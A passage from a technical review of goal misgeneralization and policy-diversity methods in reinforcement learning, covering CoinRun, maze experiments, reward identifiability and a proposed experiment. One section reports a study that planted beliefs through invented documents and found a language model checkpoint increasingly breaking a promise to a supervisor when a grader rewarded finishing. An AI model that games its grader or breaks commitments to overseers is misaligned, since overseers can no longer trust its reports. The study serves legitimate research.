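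Researchers cannot detect sabotage from low cross-play scores alone, but they can test for it by starting two agents from a position where the handshake has already succeeded. If the agents then work well together, their strategies were already compatible.

### Checking a claimed set of policies

These failures suggest five checks for any set of policies that someone presents as diverse:

1. Score the set with a measure that training did not optimise. Fu and colleagues did this when they judged their humanoids by joint torques. RePPO's Vendi Scores do not pass this check, because they use the same descriptors as its training. The new measure should also reflect how the policies solve the task, or it may be as misleading as state entropy was in football.

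2. Merge solutions that are copies under a symmetry. Counting the mirror-image attacks on the colossus map once reduces RSPO's six strategies to five and the restarts' two to one. The population trained with trajectory diversity keeps all three of its strategies. In cooperative games, it is better to record the merged copies as well, since mirror-image teams may be unable to play together.

3. Compare the set with the same number of plain restarts, given the same total training. RSPO's six strategies came from six rounds, while the restarts had only four runs. Hedayatian and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by running their own code with the diversity weights set to zero.

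4. Watch the policies, as Zhou and colleagues did in StarCraft. The judgement is more reliable if the viewer does not know which method produced each recording.

5. Change the environment and see whether the policies respond differently. It takes more than one kind of change: pushes revealed differences between the policies of SMERL's cheetah that obstacles did not.

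## Different strategies and different goals

A set of policies can pass all five checks even if every policy has the same goal. The policies then reach the same outcome by different means, and all of them would still pursue that outcome if the situation changed. Distinguishing such a set from one with several goals requires a definition of a policy's goal.

### What counts as a learned goal

A trained network has no part labelled "goal", so researchers infer its goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define a policy's behavioural objective as the reward function it appears to optimise. Any behaviour, even a falling stone's, fits some reward function, so they also test whether the policy is pursuing a goal at all.

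The test in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of the same trajectory. The system may be a device, which maps inputs to outputs by a fixed rule, or an agent, which usually picks the best action for some reward function. Newton's laws predict a stone's path better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far simpler explanation than a list of its weights. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well.

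If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}, \qquad p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of reward function $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is a similar sum over devices. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where every open square was a possible goal. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal had been in training, and the agent explanation was about eight million times as likely as the device explanation. Another policy had memorised a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The probability that it was an agent came out at 7 per cent. In larger environments the sums become intractable, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

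Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a simpler condition. They attribute a goal to a model if it scores close to the maximum on some non-trivial task in the new situation, whether or not it represents the goal internally or "wants" anything. They also require that the model could achieve the intended goal after a little extra tuning, since otherwise its failure may just be a lack of ability.

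Several goals can meet this condition at once, as in CoinRun's training levels, so a learned goal has to cover situations outside training. Two policies have different learned goals if, in some situation, both act competently but bring about different outcomes.

### Why behaviour fits several reward functions

Imagine two rooms, A on the left and B on the right, and an agent with two buttons. The right button moves it from A to B, or keeps it in B. The left button moves it from B to A, or keeps it in A. The agent always presses right. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of these three reward functions makes that the best policy:

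| Step | Being in B | Entering B | Pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A, press right | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| From B, press right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From B, press left | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| From A, press left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Being in B" and "entering B" are related by potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

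Here $\Phi$ is 0 in A and 10 in B. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so they change every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy is therefore the same under both rewards, even if someone rewires the buttons. A perfectly rational agent's choices can't reveal which reward it has, and the difference doesn't matter for predicting them.

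"Being in B" and "pressing right" look even more alike, since they give the same reward at every step. But if someone swaps the buttons, an agent whose goal is to be in B will press left, while one whose goal is to press right will end up in A. An agent's behaviour before the swap doesn't show which it will do.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. Suppose an observer knows the exact expected return of every action in one environment, which is more than any record of behaviour reveals. If the effects of an action then change, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can still assign that action any expected reward in the new one. (The proof allows rewards to depend on the state an action leads to, as "being in B" does.)

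### Four policies for CoinRun

Suppose each CoinRun level splits into an upper and a lower route of equal length, which meet again before the coin at the right-hand end. Each route could be taken by a policy that seeks the coin or by one that goes right, which gives four policies. On the upper route, the coin-seeker and the right-goer make the same moves in every training level, and the episode ends when they touch the coin, before their behavior could differ.

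| Pair of policies | Distance in training | Goal | If the coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker and right-goer, same route | zero | different | one gets it, one runs past |
| Two coin-seekers, different routes | large | same | both get it |
| Two right-goers, different routes | large | same | both run past |
| Coin-seeker and right-goer, different routes | large | different | one gets it, one runs past |

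Every distance computed from training episodes is zero between a right-goer and a coin-seeker that take the same route, and cross-entropy gives them the same score as two exact copies. If a sequential search has found the upper right-goer, its novelty rule rejects the upper coin-seeker as a duplicate. The search accepts either lower-route policy. Both earn the same return, so the objective does not favour the coin-seeker. A third policy would have to repeat one of the two routes, so the search stops at two policies, and both may be right-goers.

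A difference in training behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in goal.

A novelty rule can even lower the chance of finding both goals. Suppose each training run has a 5 per cent chance of producing a coin-seeker, whatever route it takes. Ten ordinary restarts then have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one, while the novelty search has only about a 10 per cent chance because it keeps just two policies. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but there is some reason to expect training to favour one goal over the other. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training tends to settle on simpler goals because they constrain fewer of the network's parameters, which leaves more settings that work. This is a guess, and the post proposes experiments to check it.

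The example is idealised, since two real networks would never act identically, and a coin-seeker might jump a little differently near the coin. But a threshold that counted this difference would also admit many policies that differ only in how they jump.

### What each family of methods could find

Population methods also fail to distinguish policies that take the same route. DvD's determinant is zero for any population that contains both upper-route policies, so training pushes those two policies to behave differently. Methods with a reward floor admit all four policies, then use the diversity measure to select among them by route.

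Ridge Rider has no diversity measure, so it could return two policies that act identically in training. However, its curvature comes only from the training loss. Suppose a policy's tendency to move right depends on how clearly it sees the coin and how clearly it sees the end wall, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If both signals always have the same strength $x$ in training, the loss depends only on $(w_1 + w_2)x$, and its Hessian is

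$$H = c \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

for some number $c$. The eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue $2c$, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0. The difference between the weights decides what the policy does when coin and wall come apart, and the loss is completely flat in that direction. Ridge Rider would follow $(1, 1)$ and return a policy that relies on both signals equally.

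A network with a separate pathway for each signal can have a separate ridge for each, so the result depends on the architecture. The extension of Ridge Rider that Parker-Holder and colleagues used on coloured digits would not help. It relies on differences between training environments, and the coin and the wall coincide in every CoinRun level.

Reward randomization comes closer to producing different goals, because it trains policies towards other objectives. In a game where the coin is always at the end of the level, a designer could add levels with the coin elsewhere and train one policy to get the coin and another to reach the end. Both would get full reward on the original levels, so fine-tuning on those levels would probably change them little. This would show that both goals are compatible with the training reward, but not which one ordinary training produces.

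Another option is to keep the training reward unchanged and measure $D$ on extra levels that have no reward, with the coin in random places. The two upper-route policies would then be far apart. But because the extra levels have no reward, a policy can also score well by solving the training levels and standing still or jumping into pits on the extra ones. One remedy is to count a difference only if the policy also passes a test like that of Shah and colleagues, by doing nearly as well as possible at some recognisable task on the extra levels. Even then, the search could produce contrived policies, such as one that goes left whenever the coin is not at the end.

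### When a strategy brings its own subgoal

The route a policy takes may affect which goals it learns, although the four-policy case assumes it doesn't. A strategy often includes intermediate aims, and a policy may keep pursuing them when they are no longer useful. If the lower route had a locked door, policies that took it would have to collect keys. They might then go after keys even in levels without doors, while upper-route policies would ignore the keys.

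A proof in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this plausible. If an agent's actions affect its final target only through some intermediate outcome, its behaviour looks at least as directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the target. Training on that behaviour therefore cannot distinguish pursuing the intermediate outcome as a means from pursuing it as an end.

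Shah and colleagues found such a case in a grid where agents earn a point for each apple and lose one when a monster hits them. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. Trained agents concentrate on shields while monsters are present. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps mostly stopped collecting shields at that point. The CoinRun researchers report something similar in a maze, where agents rewarded for opening chests hoarded keys.

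A subgoal can also affect the choice between equally good routes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter language model a text map of a grid with two shortest paths to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. In a grid with no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers prompted the model without training it on these grids, so the results are evidence that it tends to move towards goal-like objects, not that it retained a subgoal from a learned strategy.

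A difference in strategy is therefore some evidence of a difference in goals, especially if one strategy depends on an object or event that also occurs in other situations. The evidence is weak, as the shields example shows. Agents trained on short and long episodes used the same strategy while monsters were present, but only those trained on short episodes kept using it afterwards.

### Choice tests and the agent's beliefs

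The most direct way to compare two goals is to create a situation in which they require different actions, for example by moving the coin. But each test separates only the goals its designer had in mind. If an agent runs past the coin, its goal may be to go right or to touch the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these two by letting the agent walk through the wall, and it kept going.

An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. An agent that wants the coin but expects it at the end of the level would also run right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much beliefs matter even when the observer knows the agent's goal. In one example, a medical system wants patients to recover and has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then begin to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure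 at a certain level. Two internal models of the disease can both match all the earlier data but lead the system to recommend opposite treatments for these patients.

Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case, suppose 90 per cent of earlier patients had that blood pressure, and that treatment 1 cured 80 per cent of them and treatment 2 cured 30 per cent. The system's model may predict anything for the other 10 per cent. It must then predict that treatment 1 cures at least 72 per cent of all patients and treatment 2 at most 37 per cent, so the system will not choose treatment 2. If only 40 per cent of earlier patients had that blood pressure, the limits are at least 32 per cent for treatment 1 and at most 72 per cent for treatment 2, so the system might choose either. In CoinRun, no training level has the coin elsewhere, so someone who observes only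 training cannot rule out any decision.

### Inferring rewards and measuring goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. On CoinRun's training levels, it cannot distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the end of the level, because both explain the trajectories perfectly. Data from varied environments can distinguish them.

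An agent's mistakes can also help reveal its reward. Many algorithms assume that the worse an action is, the less often an agent picks it. Under this assumption, if an agent chooses the coin over the exit 88 per cent of the time, its choices show both that it prefers the coin and by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an agent reveals more about its reward than a perfect one, but not enough to determine how it would behave if the effects of its actions changed. They also warn that real agents rarely make mistakes in the assumed way, so the inferred reward may be wrong.

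The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a candidate goal $U$ and asks how well it predicts the agent's actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a policy that pursues $U$ with a reliability set by $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The score is zero if the goal predicts actions no better than chance. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores $\log 2$, or 0.69.

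The same example can stand in for CoinRun. Take a mouse that always goes right:

| Position of the cheese | MEG for the cheese | MEG for the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, as in training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Testing the mouse with the cheese in random positions identifies its goal, but testing with a single new position can mislead. When the cheese is always on the left, the mouse again scores 0.69 for the cheese goal, this time because it reliably avoids the cheese, and MEG does not distinguish seeking from avoiding.

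MEG also depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and a goal nobody thought of gets no score. Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse's goal could be described as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or no longer being hungry, and a researcher can always add another condition. This is a good reason not to speak of a policy's one true goal. It is less of a problem for comparing two policies, because a policy that collects a moved coin differs from one that runs past it, however their goals are described.

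### Looking inside the policy

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes on their language model to recover a rough map of the grid, including the model's own position and the goal's, and the next few moves it planned. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and its longer plans before it reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards.

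Probes can help separate beliefs from goals. If an agent's internal map puts the coin on the left and the agent competently goes right, ignorance of the coin's location is a poor explanation for its choice. Arghal and colleagues found that the model's actions broadly fitted its internal map, so some moves that looked wrong on the real grid were reasonable given that map.

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it as a goal. A policy whose goal is to move right might still represent the coin, for instance as something to land on. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a probe for goal-directedness is trained on examples that someone has already labelled as goal-directed, so it reflects that person's idea of a goal.

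### Changing what a model believes about reward

A language model may learn the goal of satisfying the grader, the program that scores its answers in training. A model with this goal behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Moving the coin separates the right-goer from the coin-seeker, but language models have no equivalent object to move. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's beliefs to tell the two goals apart.

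They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents claim that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. For the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so there is no behaviour to imitate. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use the style, the score is

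$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive score means the model follows the grader's preference. The two preferences must conflict because, when the documents described only one party, models often treated everyone else as agreeing with it, which made it impossible to tell whose preference a model was following.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

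They then tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed little. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

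| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. The test changed the model's beliefs but not the task, so it identifies a cause of the behaviour, which comparing training trajectories cannot do.

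The score does not show why the model cares about the grader. A model that values approval in itself would score the same as one that seeks approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The score also ranks only the parties named in the documents, so another influence could be stronger than any of them. A score near zero is hard to interpret, because the model may not have absorbed the documents or may fail to recall them during the task. The evidence that the score rises comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

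## Experiments where the learned goal is ambiguous

Testing goals is simpler in small video games than by changing a language model's beliefs. Researchers train agents on levels where two goals earn the same reward, then move or swap the objects and record what each agent pursues. Each agent takes little enough compute that researchers can train hundreds.

### The test environments

Langosco and colleagues built four environments of this kind from Procgen, a suite of games that generates new levels at random:

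| Environment | In training | In the test | Goals that come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Get the coin, or go right |
| Cheese maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Get the cheese, or go to the corner |
| Line maze | Yellow line anywhere | Red line and yellow gem | Follow the shape, or follow the colour |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests, or collect keys |

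*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. In the first three experiments, both goals belong to this set.

CoinRun can test whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or to move right, but the rate at which it collects the coin can mislead because the coin often lies on its path. For example, ten policies that each collect the coin in 60 per cent of levels may all have learned only to move right. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

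The experiment also showed that a policy and its critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, can favour different outcomes. The critic gave its highest values next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times that it could. A researcher who compared only the critics of several policies could therefore misjudge the policies' goals.

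The cheese maze allows finer comparisons because the cheese can be at any distance from the corner. One policy might turn aside only for cheese a few steps away, while another might cross the whole maze for it.

In the line maze, position gives no clue, so the agent has to choose between visual features. Researchers can profile each policy's preferences by changing the colours and shapes. Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. However, the agent sees a shrunken image of the maze. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the agent may not have seen the line.

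The keys and chests environment tests whether a policy has learned to collect keys as a goal in itself or only as a means of opening chests. Each chest takes one key, and the test levels have twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless. The trained agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the edge of the screen. Two policies that open every chest can be compared by how many spare keys they collect before opening the last one.

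### What plain retraining already yields

A diversity method is useful here only if it finds goals that ordinary restarts miss. That bar looks low in CoinRun, because ten restarts would probably all produce agents that go right. Langosco and colleagues report this behaviour across several random seeds, and Shah and colleagues reproduced it independently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the line maze to a five-by-five grid with no dead ends and objects in pure colours, which cut the training time per agent from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on 1,000 new levels containing a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

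The researchers measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated reaching one object first 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

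When the other object was a red line, most agents chose the gem and a few had no preference. When it was a green line, many of the same agents chose the line, others still chose the gem, and most remained competent. The accompanying post, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement*, highlights two fully capable agents from this batch. The agent with seed 3016 goes for the green line, and the agent with seed 3472 goes for the yellow gem. They bring about different outcomes in the same situation, so they have different learned goals in the sense used above, although they were trained without a diversity method.

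Much of the difference between the agent that seems to have learned a shape and the one that seems to have learned a colour comes from how the image is encoded. Agents receive separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on red can barely detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on green can detect both objects, and may then pick the line, whose shape is familiar.

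To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. In another batch, agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

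So in this maze, a method that returns one agent of each kind does no better than a few restarts. Finding rarer preferences is a harder test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true rate is one in 512, a 95 per cent chance of finding such an agent takes about 1,500 restarts, or about 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original. A single case leaves the true rate very uncertain, but a diversity method that reliably found such agents within ten or twenty policies would be worth using.

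### Mixed goals and preference scores

Some policies don't have a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese in the top right five-by-five region. In some new mazes it ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, and in others it goes to the cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often with no apparent reason for choosing one over another. They suggest that subtle features of the surroundings may decide which goal an agent pursues. Comparing two policies on only a few levels could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether they differ.

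A better description records how strongly a policy favours each of many objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Each agent then played 100 test episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

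Brown and Young then gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess ratings:

$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points means the agent reaches A first about 76 per cent of the time. The formula can fit only if the agent's choices are reasonably consistent. No set of scores can match all three choices of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

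The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of cases, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure covers almost 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Training did not require this consistency across new pairs, since each training maze contained only one rewarded object. Agents' preferences in new situations can therefore be stable enough to compare, at least in this maze.

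These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour. Results from one network and one way of drawing the objects may not hold for others.

Earlier training also left lasting preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and the agent learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values only until the goal object is worth a fixed amount $c$. If all features are equally easy to learn, a stage of training changes the feature values $w$ to

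$$w + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. With $c = 2$ and all values starting at zero, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 1, split between red and cross. The cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, and nothing reduces the value of diamonds.

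The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of cases from the training history alone, compared with 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87.1 per cent of cases.

These results suggest that fine-tuning on the original reward can leave the earlier goals partly in place, so reward randomization may be a practical way to produce policies with different goals. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of stages, so their data cannot separate the effect of training history from that of the seed.

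### Generating two reward hypotheses

Of the methods tested on these environments, the closest to a diversity method looks for several reward functions instead of several policies. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) start with an agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explores 50 levels where the coin is elsewhere, without receiving any reward. It moves mainly to the right and saves what it sees in the first 50 steps.

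An algorithm called ACE compares the new images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produces two reward functions that both fit the training data. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looks at one high-scoring image for each function and picks the right function. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximises the average of the two functions.

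The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small lead over the first row may come entirely from dodging monsters and lava. With human feedback, the lead grows from 3.6 to 16.2 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level that is better evidence of a changed goal than the average score. In it, the ACE agent jumps over the coin and turns back for it, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall.

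The comparison still favours ACE in one respect, because its agents trained on levels with moved coins and the standard agent did not. A fairer control would give the standard agent the same extra training, with a reward for moving right. The paper also gives no results for repeated training runs. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it finds the two functions or whether it would find them in another game.

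Armstrong and colleagues compare ACE to methods for classifiers such as DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs and penalises the outputs for sharing information on unlabelled examples. They knew of no earlier work that applied this approach to reinforcement learning, although SMERL had already trained several policies and picked the best one for an altered task. SMERL's variety comes from the training levels, whereas ACE uses levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. Training a separate policy on each of ACE's reward functions would give a set of policies with different goals, but Armstrong and colleagues did not try this.

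### Choosing levels that remove the ambiguity

If designers can reward the agent correctly in levels where the possible goals require different actions, they may not need several policies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to do this. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

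Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for such levels automatically. Their method uses a policy's regret in a level $\theta$, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; \theta) - J(\pi; \theta).$$

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every thousand levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of 0.999, so ordinary training would do little to correct it. But its regret is 1 in the rare level and 0 in all the others. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, so the mouse would keep getting levels where the cheese is elsewhere until it learned to go to the cheese.

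Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the share of levels that separate the goals is $\varepsilon$ or less. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level and that the adversary finds the level with the highest regret.

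To succeed, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to separate the goals in a cheese maze and in keys and chests, and about 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. In the cheese maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent. The best of them made new levels by editing existing ones and computed the exact regret by solving each level. It worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

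Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple games. The practical alternative is to estimate it by comparing the agent's current return with the highest return it has ever had in that level. In keys and chests, this estimate was often too low because an agent rarely does well by chance when there are few chests. The same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

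The adversary also needs access to levels that separate the goals. If no training level does, the method works only if the adversary's edits can create one. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (2024) used an environment where random level settings were very unlikely to produce varied goal positions. Two regret-based methods failed to find these positions, but the paper's own method, a quality-diversity search over levels instead of policies, found them.

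Minimax-regret training also needs the correct reward in every level the adversary picks. Designers may not have it, or may not have realised there is a choice to make. A set of policies with different goals could help before designers specify the reward, because the levels where the policies disagree are the ones where designers need to decide what they want. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses CoinRun to study another approach, which is to train the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

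### A proposed experiment

No published study appears to have run Ridge Rider, RSPO, DvD, SMERL or DOMiNO on any of these environments. This is surprising because Pacchiano and colleagues introduced Ridge Rider with a similar problem, a classifier that recognises sheep by the green grass behind them. Robustness tests of diversity methods usually change the robot's body or surroundings but keep the goal the same. For example, *AutoQD* counts how many policies still earn 70 or 90 per cent of the best original return after the robot's mass changes.

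The simplified line maze would be a good starting point, because plain retraining there takes little compute and its results are known. The experiment would train 100 plain agents on the yellow line and divide them at random into ten sets of ten. Each diversity method would also produce ten sets of ten, using the same rewarded levels and the same total number of training steps. Ridge Rider would probably need a much smaller network, with its own plain agents for comparison, because its curvature estimates are so noisy.

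SMERL and DOMiNO need an extra control that gives each policy a separate network. Both methods put all their policies in one network, so the ten policies might share the layers that process the image and rely on the same colour channel. The control would show whether this limits the variety of goals.

Only policies that earn nearly the same training return as the plain agents should count. If seven of a method's ten policies qualify, they should be compared with seven plain agents drawn at random. Otherwise a method could appear to find new goals when it has only produced agents that fall short of that return.

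Each method would run in two versions. One would measure diversity only on the rewarded levels, as the published methods do, and the other would also measure it on unrewarded levels containing pairs of objects. Those unrewarded levels must exclude the pairs used in the final test, or the method would be optimising the measure used to evaluate it. One version of the plain agents should also encounter the unrewarded levels, in case exposure alone changes their preferences.

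The final test would run each frozen policy on 1,000 levels for each of three pairs: green line and yellow gem, red line and yellow gem, and red line and green line. This keeps the standard error of each preference to at most 1.6 percentage points. A policy counts as preferring an object if it reaches that object first at least 70 per cent of the time, and as having no preference if it reaches neither object first that often. With three possible results for each pair, there are 27 possible profiles. Fitting Brown and Young's scores to a larger number of pairs would show whether each policy's choices are consistent enough for its profile to be meaningful.

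The result to beat is the number of profiles in a plain set. If a share $p_i$ of plain agents has profile $i$, a set of $n$ agents contains on average

$$\sum_i \big(1 - (1 - p_i)^n\big)$$

different profiles. Suppose the shares are 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent. Ten plain agents then cover 2.7 profiles on average, so a method that finds two has done worse than restarting. The policies in a set influence one another, so the statistical comparison should treat each set as one observation, not each policy.

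If the argument about four CoinRun policies is right, measuring diversity on the rewarded levels will make the routes through the maze more varied without adding profiles. If it does add profiles, strategies and goals are more closely linked than that argument assumes. If only the version with unrewarded levels beats the plain agents, the choice of situations matters more than the choice of algorithm.

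The next experiment should use CoinRun, with every training coin at the right-hand end of the level. Plain retraining seems to produce almost only policies that go right in this setting, so even one competent policy that regularly turned back for a coin it had passed would be a new result.
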